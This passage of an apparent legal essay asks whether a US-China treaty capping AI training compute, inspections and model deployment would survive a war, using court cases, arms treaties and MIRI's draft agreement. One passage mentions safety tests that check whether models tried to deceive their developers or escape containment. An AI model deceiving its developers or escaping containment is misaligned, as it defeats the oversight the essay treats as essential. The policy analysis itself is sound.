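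The company whose model passed its safety evaluation a month before the war has a weaker claim than any of these owners. Chae Chan Ping's lawyers made a similar argument about his certificate of return. They said he had accepted an offer from the United States by giving up his residence and traveling to China, and that his right to come back had vested as completely as title to land under a deed. The U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress could still take the right away. An evaluation certificate would look more like property if it passed to anyone who bought the model. Even then, the company would need the certificate only if the deployment limit survived, because without the limit it could use the model freely.

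Sutherland's reasons in *Karnuth* help distinguish the three executory limits. Of the three, inspection most resembles free crossing. It exists only because of the treaty, it requires each country to trust visitors from the other, and it would bring people working for an enemy into sensitive buildings. An American judge could easily treat it as ended.

The training cap shares only some of these features. It too exists only because of the treaty. The International Law Commission points out that a state must still perform any duty it would owe under international law without the treaty, but no general rule of that law limits how much computation a country may use to train a model. But the cap doesn't let anyone cross a border, so it creates no opportunity for treason or spying.

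It is harder to say whether the cap rests on mutual trust. Scher and colleagues designed the monitoring in MIRI's draft assuming that the United States and China would suspect each other of cheating. While inspectors are at work, each side can rely on their findings. If the inspectors leave because of a war, the cap then depends on trust between enemies and looks more like the right that Cook and Danelon lost.

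The deployment limit falls between the two. A country can refrain from using a new model without admitting visitors, but the evaluation might involve foreign experts or a shared testing body. A judge might find that the country could continue evaluations alone, or that an agreed evaluation was impossible without the enemy's cooperation.

### Whether a lasting cap resembles a boundary

A defender of the training cap could respond that it belongs with Washington's permanent arrangements of national rights. The cap settles how far each country may go in developing a dangerous technology, much as a boundary settles which territory each may govern. In both cases, each party expects the other to respect the limit for the foreseeable future.

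The best precedents for this argument are treaties that make a country permanently neutral, as the European powers did for Switzerland, Belgium and Luxembourg in the nineteenth century. The International Law Commission groups these treaties with boundary treaties. It quotes Lord McNair, a British judge and authority on treaties, who explained that war did not end them because their purpose was to create a permanent status. Respecting a country's neutrality is a continuing duty, as obeying the training cap would be. The Commission goes further than Washington did, since it considers that war neither terminates nor suspends such treaties.

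A 1910 arbitration also gives the argument some support. Britain contended that the War of 1812 had ended the fishing rights that the 1783 treaty recognized for Americans off the North Atlantic coast. The tribunal disagreed, observing that many treaty obligations are not annulled by war, "but at most" suspended. Britain had to respect the fishing rights every season, so its obligation was ongoing, unlike a completed transfer of territory.

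However, the AI limit differs from a boundary because it depends on the treaty staying in force. The Commission explains that when a treaty transfers territory, the resulting rights are permanent, not the treaty itself. Two countries would therefore keep their territories even if their boundary treaty lost its legal force. Without the AI treaty, nothing in international law would require either country to stay below 10^24 FLOP.

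Neutralization is a better comparison, but it is also a promise about war. A guarantee of Belgian neutrality would be nearly worthless if it lapsed whenever Belgium's neighbors started fighting. Washington's passage covered treaties that professed "to deal with the case of war as well as of peace." The model treaty contains nothing about war, so somebody would have to persuade the judge that the training cap was meant to apply in wartime.

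The intended length of the limits is another difficulty. Scher and colleagues want their agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. They suggest that governments might lift the restrictions after researchers had spent several years building a record of solving problems in alignment, the task of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Such a limit has no fixed term but is not meant to last forever, which is almost exactly how Sutherland read the word "permanent" in the Jay Treaty.

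An American judge would therefore probably reject the comparison with a boundary. Even a judge who accepted it might not stop the Department of Defense's training run, because under Washington's approach a permanent arrangement can still be suspended while the war lasts. The argument would be more useful after the war, when it could support restoring the training cap without a new Senate vote.

### What could happen during a suspension

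Suspending extradition delayed Italy but did it little other harm. Argento was still in Ohio when the treaty resumed, and the evidence against him was still available. The training cap is different because developers could do so much during even a short suspension.

Suppose that an American company has a cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s. An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Large training runs use only part of this capacity, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. If the company achieves 40 percent, its cluster performs

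100,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second.

At that rate the cluster would reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP in about 7 hours. The run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP for the Department of Defense would take about 35 hours. OpenAI used roughly that much computing to train gpt-oss-120B, according to the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. A run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, fifty times the cap, would take about 15 days.

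These times leave out the weeks or months engineers need to prepare data and test code. But a company could do much of that work before the war without breaking the model treaty, which limits only training. Wars also last much longer than two weeks. The formal state of war between the United States and Italy lasted five years and nine months. Over such a period the same cluster could perform about 7 × 10^27 FLOP, or 7,000 times the cap, divided among as many models as its owner wanted.

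Scher and colleagues recognize that leaving chips in existence makes this kind of breakout quick. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments instead dismantled the chips and the industry that produces them. They chose to keep the chips so that people could keep using existing AI systems safely, which means the main limit on training is still a promise.

A revived training cap would not apply to models finished during the war, so any restriction on them would have to come from the deployment limit. Smith's ruling in *Gallina* gives some support for such a restriction. The revived extradition treaty applied to robberies committed during its suspension because Italy made its request after the suspension ended. Similarly, a deployment limit could apply to a model trained during the war if the company first deployed it after the limit revived.

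The comparison is imperfect because robbery was a crime in Italy throughout the war, whereas the company would have broken no treaty limit by training its model. Still, forbidding future use of the model would not punish the company for having trained it. The company would have a stronger reply based on the wording of the model treaty, which restricts the use of a "newly trained" model. It could say that a model several years old, perhaps already running on military networks, was no longer new.

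The parties might also dispute whether the treaty revives. Under the International Law Commission's draft articles, one party can call for a suspended treaty to resume without the others' agreement, but whether it resumes depends on factors such as the treaty's purpose and the nature of the conflict. Another rule may release a party after a fundamental change of circumstances. Suppose the United States came out of the war with a model trained on fifty times the permitted computing and China did not. China might argue that a cap meant to keep both countries below the same level could not simply resume, because it would now stop China from catching up.

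## What the parties intended when the text does not mention war

The model treaty does not mention war, so a judge applying the intention test would have to infer what the parties meant from its other terms, the negotiations and similar treaties. Several arms treaties have rules for wartime, but their drafters made opposite choices.

### Where a judge would look

International lawyers interpret treaties under Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. *The Legality of Nuclear-Weapons Sharing Arrangements Under International Law* (Colangelo, 2025) explains that the United States never joined that convention but accepts it as customary law. An interpreter starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Later conduct also counts if it shows that the parties agree on the meaning. The negotiating record can confirm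 a reading, or help settle the meaning if it is still ambiguous or the result would be absurd. American judges use much the same materials. In *Medellín*, the Supreme Court began with the text and treated the drafting history and the parties' later understanding as aids.

The wording of the training cap favors applying it in wartime. "No party may use more than 10^24 FLOP" has no time limit, and the model treaty does not exempt armed forces, whose main job is to fight. But in *Karnuth*, the commuters lost even though the treaty they relied on said "at all times", so a judge would want more evidence of the parties' intent than an unqualified sentence.

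The cap's purpose is harder to establish, because governments could sign the same limit for different reasons. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, lists several dangers that might motivate them: autonomous AI systems, military AI that upsets mutual deterrence, engineered pandemics and rising unemployment. Parties who feared an AI that nobody could control would have wanted the cap to continue in wartime. Parties worried mainly about unemployment would probably not have expected an army to observe the cap during a war to protect jobs. If the parties wanted to preserve a military balance, the cap had partly failed once the fighting began, although each side might still fear losing an unrestrained race. A preamble that named the danger would help the judge considerably.

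A treaty's duration is weaker evidence of what the parties intended. Sutherland read "permanent" in the Jay Treaty to mean only that an article had no fixed term, and a judge could read "unlimited duration" the same way. Nor would a short term prove that the parties meant the limit to lapse in war. Finke recommends that an AI agreement last five years, with a possible two-year extension. A government might accept a limit that binds even in wartime more readily for five years than for fifty.

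### Arms treaties with rules for wartime

In 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their navies. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, no new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches in caliber. The parties also capped the total tonnage of replacement battleships at 525,000 tons each for the Americans and the British and 315,000 for the Japanese. Like a FLOP limit, these limits used measurable quantities as proxies for military power.

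Article XXII let a party suspend most of its obligations for the period of hostilities if it was in a war that "in its opinion" affected its naval defense, according to the official text from the British foreign ministry (FCDO, 1924). It first had to notify the other parties that the emergency required this. The others would then consult about temporary changes, and if they could not agree, any of them could suspend its obligations too. After the war, all five parties would meet to consider whether to modify the treaty.

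Two obligations continued regardless. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), part of the official American diplomatic document series *Foreign Relations of the United States*, contains their text. Article XIII barred the parties from turning ships marked for scrapping back into warships, with one exception for aircraft carriers. Article XVII barred a party at war from using a warship that it was building for another country. That rule applied only in wartime, so allowing parties to suspend it during a war would have made it useless. An AI treaty could borrow both ideas. Chips marked for destruction would stay out of use, and a country at war could not take over a cluster that one of its companies was building for a neutral customer.

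Article XIV of the naval treaty also banned the parties from preparing merchant ships to carry weapons, apart from strengthening their decks for smaller guns, but only "in time of peace." That ban lapsed by its own terms when war began, whereas a party had to give notice before it exceeded the limits on battleships. The five governments apparently did not rely on war to release them automatically, even from limits on the ships they would fight with.

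Later drafters instead ruled out exceptions explicitly. Each party to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 undertakes "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 uses almost the same phrase, "never under any circumstances." Both treaties cover development as well as possession, so they are closer to a training cap than a rule about firing a weapon would be.

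Even so, a party can leave either convention during a war. Both allow withdrawal for "extraordinary events," on about three months' notice, and neither delays withdrawal by a state at war. A government that gave notice on the first day of a war could be out by the fourth month, although the general prohibition on using such weapons would still bind it.

The 1997 Ottawa convention, which bans antipersonnel landmines, does not let states leave during an armed conflict. Withdrawal normally takes effect after six months, but a state that is in an armed conflict at that point remains bound until the conflict ends. In 2025, Ukraine announced that it was suspending the convention during its war with Russia instead of withdrawing. Finke reports that Article 17 of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has a similar rule, with a notice period of 12 months.

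The United States and China have joined the biological and chemical weapons conventions, but they have not joined either of the two treaties that delay withdrawal during a war. Finke notes that no country with nuclear weapons has signed the nuclear ban. Given this record, a judge could not simply assume that the two governments had meant to give up their freedom to leave an AI treaty during a war.

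The Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organization, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. In Article 3, its negotiators placed national defense outside the convention's scope, and a separate paragraph excuses parties from applying it to activities that protect their national security. The convention therefore does not restrict a defense ministry even in peacetime, so the ministry needs no release from it in wartime.

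The table shows invented wording for the training cap based on each of these models. The last column concerns the training run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP for the Department of Defense in the second month of the war.

| Drafting model | The training cap rewritten to match | Effect on the run |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | A party at war may suspend the cap, after notice, until hostilities end | Permitted if the United States has given notice |
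| Biological and chemical weapons conventions | No party may ever exceed the cap under any circumstances, but a party may withdraw on three months' notice | Forbidden, but a notice sent on the first day of the war would soon take effect |
| Landmine convention and nuclear ban | A party in an armed conflict when its notice period ends remains bound until the conflict ends | Forbidden until the war is over |
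| Council of Europe AI convention | The cap does not apply to national defense | Permitted in war and peace |
| Model treaty | No party may exceed the cap | Disputed |

### The American reading of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The best-documented argument about an arms treaty that does not state whether it applies in wartime concerns the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Under it, countries with nuclear weapons promise not to transfer them, or control over them, to anyone, and the other parties promise not to receive them.

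This was a problem for the United States, which kept nuclear bombs at bases in allied countries and still does. Colangelo cites an estimate of 100 bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey in 2024. American personnel control them in peacetime, but in a war allied crews could receive authority to use them, which looks very much like a transfer of control.

American officials addressed the problem in answers to their allies' questions, and sent the Soviet Union their interpretation on April 28, 1967. They said that keeping bombs on allied territory involved no transfer unless there was a decision to go to war, after which "the treaty would no longer be controlling." They did not say whose decision would count, or whether the treaty would end or only pause. Taken literally, their explanation would let a government escape the treaty by deciding to go to war.

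Hood (2025), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*, rejects this reading. The treaty refers to war only in its preamble, and nothing there suggests that the obligations stop when one breaks out. Under Article X, a party may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject matter have jeopardized its supreme interests. Hood argues that this lets each country decide whether an emergency justifies withdrawal, so a war does not end the treaty automatically. She finds support in the International Law Commission's draft articles, which apply the ordinary rules of interpretation to the question of whether war ends a treaty.

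Hood thinks the American explanation could not override that reading, because a document from one negotiator counts only if all the negotiators had access to it and it reflected a common understanding. Nicholas Katzenbach, the US Under Secretary of State, conceded in April 1968 that the Soviets could not be expected to be bound by "unilateral interpretations." Some other governments did not know about the American explanation. The United States published it eight days after the treaty opened for signature, when 56 countries had already signed. A Swedish diplomat confirmed in 1999 that Sweden had not known about it.

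Colangelo gives the Soviet silence more weight. American officials had told Moscow what they thought the treaty meant, and in international law a state that fails to object when an objection is called for may lose the right to object later. He quotes a Soviet comment that Moscow was not "enthusiastic" about some of the American interpretations but agreed that the treaty permitted whatever it did not prohibit. However, the telegram he cites for this is dated January 1967, three months before the written explanation. A briefing paper of March 25, 1967, in the National Security Archive (1967) collection, suggested that American officials begin their answer with "We can never be sure" if asked how they could be sure the Soviets would not interpret the treaty differently.

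Colangelo's main legal argument also fits peacetime better than wartime. Under Article 31, a term has a special meaning if the parties intended one, and he argues that "transfer" and "control" acquired such meanings in the talks between Washington and Moscow. Those meanings may justify keeping American bombs in Germany. His argument does not show that the whole treaty stops applying when war begins, because the treaty contains no term on that subject that the parties could have given a special meaning. Hood has the better argument on that question.

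The episode still makes it harder to infer the parties' intentions from a treaty's silence. Hood describes how American negotiators deliberately drafted ambiguous wording that might satisfy the Soviets while leaving room for NATO's arrangements. If the United States and China could not agree on whether a training cap should bind them in wartime, they might likewise leave the question open by not mentioning war. There would then be no shared intention on that question for a judge to find.

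An American judge might also give more weight to one government's statement than an international tribunal would. In *United States v. Stuart* (1989), the Supreme Court consulted Senate records to interpret a tax treaty with Canada, although Justice Scalia objected that the Senate's understanding was not necessarily Canada's. If the Secretary of State had assured senators, before they approved the AI treaty, that the training cap would no longer apply once the country was at war, the Department of Defense would quote that assurance in court. The neutral parties would reply that they had not been consulted.

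### Two opposite inferences from silence

The Department could also point to the biological and chemical weapons conventions, in which the United States and China both accepted the words "never under any circumstances," or something very close to them. It could argue that their negotiators therefore knew how to make a limit apply in wartime, and that a judge should not add those words to the AI treaty when the negotiators left them out.

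Opponents of the training run could make the same kind of argument from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which let a party at war suspend its arms limits. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, similarly, exempts the armed forces. Opponents could argue that negotiators know how to write such exceptions, and that a judge should not add one to the model treaty when its parties chose not to.

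Each argument assumes that one group of negotiators had another group's treaty in mind. A contrast within a single treaty is much better evidence, because the same people wrote both provisions. Article 10 of the Jay Treaty, for example, protected private debts and bank deposits from confiscation "in any event of war," while the article on crossing the border had no such words. The model treaty has no such contrast, since none of its three limits mentions war.

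The meaning of the treaty's silence depends largely on what the negotiators thought would happen if they wrote nothing. Negotiators who believed that war usually suspends treaties between enemies, as Justice Miller remarked in 1884, would add a clause only if they wanted the cap to stay in force. Those who relied on the International Law Commission's 2011 draft articles would expect the cap to continue, and would add a clause only if they wanted a way out of it. The negotiators of a future AI treaty would know the Commission's work, but they would also know *Karnuth*, so careful American lawyers could not be confident that an American court would start from the Commission's principle.

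The kind of limit matters too. The naval treaty let each country keep battleships and fight with them, and regulated only their number and size. The countries that banned germ weapons or landmines thought the weapon itself was unacceptable, so a war gave them no reason to allow it. In form, the training cap looks more like the naval limits than a moral prohibition, because it is an adjustable number with a safety margin. Scher and colleagues set their threshold below the level at which they expected models to become dangerous, to leave room for better algorithms, and Finke expects governments to raise such a limit in stages as the risks decline.

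The cap's purpose could still place it closer to the bans. If the preamble stated that a model above the limit might escape control and kill people on both sides, a judge could reasonably conclude that the parties meant to prohibit such models even during a war. Without such a statement, the judge would probably treat the cap as an ordinary arms limit.

### Exit and the use of force in the AI draft

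The draft by Scher and colleagues would give a judge more evidence of the parties' intent than the model treaty would, because its articles on withdrawal and the use of force suggest what the parties expected in a war.

Under Article XV, the agreement has unlimited duration. A party may withdraw with 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the agreement's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. Hood relied on similar terms in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. If the United States gave notice on the day war broke out, the cap would still bind it in the second month of the war and for ten months after that. Finke proposes only four months' notice, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data center to date, but even that would not lift the cap in time for the run.

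During the notice period, a withdrawing state must also either move all its large chip clusters out of its territory and into the control of someone the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond anything they could readily find in earlier treaties. They want barriers to withdrawal because one country's departure could lead others to follow and race toward superintelligence.

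This requirement supports a strong argument that the cap should remain in force after a war starts. If war ended the cap automatically, a country that started a war could keep every chip and train whatever it liked, while one that withdrew openly would have to surrender its chips first. The drafters are unlikely to have meant to make war an easier way to leave the treaty than withdrawal. The government could reply that the drafters did not think about war, because no country would hand over its most advanced computers during one, under the supervision of a council on which its enemy had a seat.

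Article XII authorizes a party to take "Protective Actions" when there is credible evidence that any state, including another party, is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement or is about to do so. These actions may include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and the party that takes them must publicly explain its purpose and the conditions under which it will stop. The other parties agree not to retaliate and not to treat a strike that meets these requirements as aggression.

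An earlier part of the text could bring an ordinary training run within this article. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains a presumption that any unauthorized AI development above the limits aims at superintelligence. Under that version, a commercial run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP in peacetime could expose a data center in Virginia to a Chinese strike.

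Someone defending the training cap could argue that an agreement with these rules must survive at least some fighting, because the ban on retaliation and the duty to stop have no use until one party has attacked another. If the first attack ended the agreement, a strike meant to enforce the cap would release the target from it, and the target could lawfully restart the prohibited run on its remaining chips.

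But the drafters tried to keep a protective strike from becoming a war. A party may not use one to seize territory, change a regime or pursue broader military aims, and it must stop once the coalition verifies that the threat is over. These rules make sense for a few missiles aimed at a data center, but little sense between two countries already at war. If China bombed the Virginia site in the second month of a general war, no American judge would hold that the United States had promised not to retaliate.

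The draft's institutions also depend on cooperation. The Executive Council must review every protective action, and because it acts by consensus, the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. The version that accompanies the book would work better in wartime. Its council has fifteen members and can decide most matters by majority vote, so it could keep working while two members were at war, as long as ten attended.

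Article XV also supports the government's case. A state that has left the agreement remains open to protective actions if it tries to build superintelligence. The drafters evidently expected the other parties to restrain such a state by force even though the cap no longer bound it. On this view, they would not have needed the cap to bind two countries already at war.

Article XII therefore supports only the narrow conclusion that a limited strike would not release either side from the training cap. For a general war, the surrender of chips under Article XV is better evidence. Even that argument assumes that the drafters chose each provision with the legal alternatives in mind. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies describes the drafters of its version as "not well-versed in international law," and they expect experts to review and renegotiate the text. A judge would therefore learn less from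 an omission in this text than from one by experienced treaty lawyers.

### The silent model treaty

The model treaty has no protective actions, no requirement to surrender chips and, as defined so far, no exit clause. Finke quotes the Vienna Convention's rules for treaties without an exit clause. A party may leave if all the others consent, if the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. It may also leave because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, their consent depended on the earlier circumstances, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. The United States could hardly claim that its negotiators did not foresee a war with China. The Convention expressly leaves open how an outbreak of hostilities affects a treaty, so these rules are only a guide.

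A judge might be reluctant to find that the United States had no way out of the cap, and so might infer that the parties meant war to release them. An ordinary withdrawal clause would make the cap more likely to survive the start of a war. If the treaty allowed withdrawal on three months' notice, the judge could hold the government to the cap while leaving it free to withdraw. A government that had not even given notice would struggle to explain why a court should release it.

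With or without that clause, the inference that the training cap continues in wartime is somewhat stronger than the inference that it lapses. The cap already covers the armed forces and has no time limit, and the judge can apply it as written. To find that it lapsed, the judge would have to add a wartime exception, which governments have written explicitly when they wanted one. The advantage is small, and an assurance to the Senate, an uncontradicted remark in the negotiating record, or a preamble about economic stability could reverse it.

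The inference is much weaker for inspection. Parties who wanted inspectors from an enemy country to keep working during a war would have needed to settle how the inspectors would enter, who would protect them and what they could see. The model treaty doesn't settle any of this, which suggests that the parties expected inspections to stop. The inference is also weaker for the deployment limit, to the extent that its safety evaluation requires experts from both sides.

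If inspections stop, a court would have to decide whether the cap is severable from them. The preamble to the version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* recognizes that the treaty's stability depends on verification. Satellites would still provide some information. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centers with as few as 10,000 H100s from their size and power use. But a satellite image of a data center in Guizhou would not show whether its chips were training a new model or running an old one. The government could plausibly argue that neither country had agreed to obey a cap without being able to check that the other was obeying it too.

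## Whether AI limits are compatible with fighting a war

When a treaty's wording and history leave it unclear what the parties wanted in wartime, American judges can ask whether enforcing a provision would interfere with the war. Cardozo, then a judge on New York's highest court, set out this compatibility test in *Techt v. Hughes*, and the Supreme Court adopted it in *Clark v. Allen*. Both cases concerned inherited property, so neither court had to apply the test to a provision that limits what an army may use.

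### An inheritance in New York

In 1911 Sara Hannigan, an American, married Frederick Techt, who lived in the United States but was a citizen of Austria-Hungary. Under a 1907 statute, an American woman who married a foreigner took his nationality. The United States declared war on Austria-Hungary on December 7, 1917. Twenty days later Sara's father died without a will, leaving real estate in New York City. Sara claimed a share, and her sister, Elizabeth Hughes, opposed the claim.

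New York let citizens and "alien friends" inherit land. A lower court had decided that Techt was a friend, but Cardozo held that she was legally an enemy because she was the subject of a country at war with the United States, though nobody had questioned her loyalty. She could inherit only through an 1848 treaty with Austria, which gave a foreign heir two years to sell inherited land and take the money out of the country. Cardozo read this as a right to own the land in the meantime. Her father had still been alive when the war began, so she had no vested right to protect, and her claim depended on the treaty still being in force.

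Cardozo complained that the books on the subject were "vague and wavering," and he took from them only the principle that courts enforce treaty provisions compatible with hostilities, unless someone has expressly ended them, and reject the others. If the President and Congress have not acted, a judge should ask whether the disputed provision is "inconsistent with the policy or safety of the nation in the emergency of ..." If it is, the judge presumes that the parties meant it only for peacetime. The compatibility test is therefore partly a way of guessing what the parties intended when there is no better evidence.

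Techt's inheritance was easily compatible with fighting the war. The government already allowed peaceful enemy aliens to buy and sell property in the United States, and Cardozo thought that a policy "not outraged by purchase will not be outraged by inheritance." Even an heir living in enemy territory could do little harm, because an official called the alien property custodian would hold the land and keep any proceeds in the country. Enforcing the treaty also preserved the same right for Americans who inherited land in Austria.

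Cardozo drew on rules that the Institute of International Law, an association of scholars, had adopted in 1912. Under those rules, countries at war must keep observing any treaty they can still carry out in practice, and may depart from it only as far and for as long as the war requires. But under the same rules, war ends alliances, other political treaties and treaties related to the cause of the war.

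The last two exceptions might cover the model treaty. A limit on rival powers' technology is much more political than a rule about heirs. If the war started when China bombed a data center in Virginia that it suspected of exceeding the training cap, the treaty would also be closely related to the cause of the war. Cardozo did not have to apply these exceptions, and he warned judges not to decide by a treaty's label, so a judge who followed him would still have to examine what the cap does.

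### A will in California

Alvina Wagner of California signed her will on December 23, 1941, twelve days after the United States declared war on Germany. She left everything to four relatives in Germany and died the next year. Six relatives in California claimed the estate, arguing that state law barred the Germans from inheriting. In 1943 the alien property custodian took over whatever the Germans had inherited, and then sued for the whole estate. The American government was therefore defending an enemy's treaty right to inherit, because it could take only what the Germans had inherited.

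In *Clark v. Allen* (1947), Justice William O. Douglas applied Cardozo's test to a 1923 treaty with Germany, which gave heirs three years to sell inherited land and withdraw the money. Douglas had no reliable evidence of what the two governments had intended apart from the treaty's words, so he compared the treaty with wartime policy. The Trading with the Enemy Act and the orders under it prohibited commercial dealings with Germans and stopped money from leaving the country for their benefit, so he assumed that the rights to sell the land and withdraw the proceeds had ended. But the Act also let the President forbid enemy aliens from acquiring property, and nobody had used that power against inheritance, so Douglas concluded that the right to inherit land had survived.

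The treaty did not explicitly grant a right to inherit, but courts had inferred one from the right to sell. The Supreme Court kept this inferred right while assuming that the two written rights had ended. A judge may therefore divide even a single sentence of a treaty and enforce only the part that does not interfere with the war.

These precedents have a weakness as support for enforcing an AI limit. Letting Techt inherit did almost no harm to the war effort, and the ruling on Wagner's land helped the government. Cardozo's test is much harder to meet when the provision stops the armed forces from getting something they want.

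### What the training cap would withhold

The training cap fares well on the practical part of the test because a country can obey it without any dealings with the enemy. Paying an heir in Germany, by contrast, meant sending money to enemy territory. Cardozo quoted James Kent, an early American jurist, who wrote that duties "not necessarily suspended by the war" remain in full force, and the duty to refrain from a training run fits that description.

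Policy and safety are harder. The Department of Defense would tell the judge that it needed the 5 × 10^24 FLOP run to build, say, a model that could find weaknesses in Chinese military networks. The judge would then want to know how much better this model would be than one the Department could lawfully use.

One alternative to the proposed run is to use a model trained before the treaty took effect. The model treaty does not withdraw those models, and many of them were trained with more computing than the proposed run would use. But the war starts some years later, and algorithms would have improved by then. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, the proposed run would be equivalent after three years to one of about 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP with the older methods. It could easily produce a better model than any from before the treaty.

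A better comparison is with a new model trained just below the cap, since the Department could use the improved algorithms there too. The proposed run uses five times as much computing. At the same rate of improvement, the time t that it would take for better algorithms to make up for that difference is given by

3^t = 5, so t = ln 5 / ln 3 ≈ 1.5 years.

On this rough estimate, the cap would delay the Department's model by about a year and a half. For a run fifty times the cap, the delay would be about three and a half years. Such delays could matter greatly in a long war but very little in one that ended after three months. The estimate assumes that research continues at its usual pace, which the restrictions in MIRI's draft are meant to prevent.

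The cap's effect on the war also depends on whether the enemy complies. If China is staying below 10^24 FLOP too, the cap restrains both armies and may not change the balance between them much. It could still hurt the United States more, because the United States is ahead in AI. Scher and colleagues list the loss of that lead among the drawbacks of their agreement. If China abandoned the cap in the first week of the war, American compliance would give China an advantage. Cardozo gave weight to the benefits that Americans received in return under the Austrian treaty, and in this case they would receive hardly any.

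A judge would have trouble checking the government's reasons for wanting a training run that exceeds the treaty's limits. The best evidence about Chinese training would come from intelligence agencies, which work for the same government that wants the training run. Few judges would reject a general's sworn statement that a new model could save American lives.

### The cap as protection for the country that keeps it

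Opponents of the training run could argue that the government has confused the nation's safety with its military strength. Unlike an extra battleship, which did not threaten the navy that owned it, a sufficiently capable AI might threaten the country that trained it if its developers could not control it. On this view, the cap protects the United States even if no other country obeys it, so Cardozo's test favors enforcement.

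Scher and colleagues offer some evidence that the danger is real. They write that many experts put the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction at around 10 percent. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has put the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization at 10 to 25 percent. Given these estimates, the government could not easily dismiss such fears as one nonprofit's theory.

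However, these estimates concern AI far more capable than any human, not the particular training run in this case. A government lawyer would point out that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about as much computing as the proposed run, and DeepSeek-R1 only slightly less. The public has been able to download both since 2025, and neither has caused a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because, they admit, nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous. Opponents would reply that the same amount of computing, used with algorithms several years newer, might produce a very different kind of model, which may be true, but they would need to prove it.

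Evidence about the training run itself would matter more than surveys. A judge would want to see how similar models, trained with similar methods just below the cap, behaved in safety tests, including whether any had tried to deceive their developers or escape containment. Engineers could testify about whether they could shut the new model down and who would have access to it. The opponents' best document might be an official finding, made when the United States joined the treaty, that models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP could endanger the country. The Department would then have to explain why that danger no longer applied in wartime.

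It might answer that American restraint is useless if China keeps training. Scher and colleagues themselves say that a halt has to extend to all countries. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

Unilateral restraint could still reduce the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that the American and Chinese projects each had an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The combined risk would be 1 − 0.9² = 19 percent, so the United States would cut it almost in half by staying out. But this calculation leaves out the harm of losing the war and any chance that an American model could help contain a Chinese one. Courts have no established method for comparing dangers of this kind.

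If the evidence were evenly balanced, a strict follower of Cardozo would enforce the cap, because Cardozo thought courts that refuse to apply a treaty should limit the refusal to "the needs of the occasion." He said this about an inheritance, where a mistake would have done the country very little harm. If a war were going badly, most judges would probably give the army the benefit of the doubt.

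Cardozo's advice is more useful for keeping the exception small. A judge who thinks the Department needs its training run can still enforce the cap against developers with no military need to exceed it. For example, stopping a company from using more than 10^24 FLOP to train a model that writes advertisements would not weaken the country's defense. *Clark* supports enforcing the cap against some developers and not others.

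Models would cross the division, because the same model can serve both purposes. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues point out that an army can retask a model built for logistics or surveillance to choose targets. A company could do the reverse, training a large model for the Department and later selling it to advertisers. Only a limit on deployment would prevent that sale.

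### Limits on using a model

The deployment limit is the same for a chatbot for shoppers, an army's payroll software and a system that helps aim missiles. A judge applying Cardozo's test would probably treat the three differently.

Suppose the agreed evaluation includes a check that no model can launch a nuclear weapon without a human decision. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, urges the major nuclear powers to make a formal commitment of this kind. Such a rule would have little purpose if it lapsed when war began, since war is when somebody might consider a launch. Cardozo placed treaties that regulate the conduct of hostilities among those that survive war, because the parties' intention is clear. However, Kimball says that governments have no agreed definition of human control, so a judge could be unsure what the rule required even if it was clearly still in force.

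Rules about conventional targeting are in a similar position. On February 28, 2026, the first day of a new round of American and Israeli strikes on Iran, a Tomahawk missile destroyed an elementary school in the city of Minab. Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead. Wan and colleagues cite a *Military Times* investigation, which found that an AI system called Maven had probably used old data that still listed the school as a military compound. A requirement to test whether targeting software relies on outdated records would be a rule about how to fight, and it would support the duty armies already have in wartime to distinguish civilians from soldiers. The government could object that testing takes time, but it would struggle to argue that the parties meant the rule to apply only in peacetime.

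Most military uses of AI are more ordinary, such as planning deliveries, translating intercepted messages or writing code. A requirement to evaluate a new model before using it for these tasks looks more like the cap on training, and is not a rule about the conduct of hostilities. Its effect on the war would depend on how long the evaluation took and who carried it out. If an American laboratory could finish in two weeks, the delay might be worth it, since unreliable software also harms soldiers. If the treaty required a Chinese evaluator to sign the certificate, no new model could reach the army during the war, and a judge would almost certainly find the requirement incompatible with the war.

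Civilian uses are the easiest to keep under the limit. A retailer that has to wait for a new chatbot loses some sales, but the delay doesn't affect the war. Some cases would be borderline, such as a model that protects a power company's network from Chinese hackers, which the government could fairly call part of the national defense.

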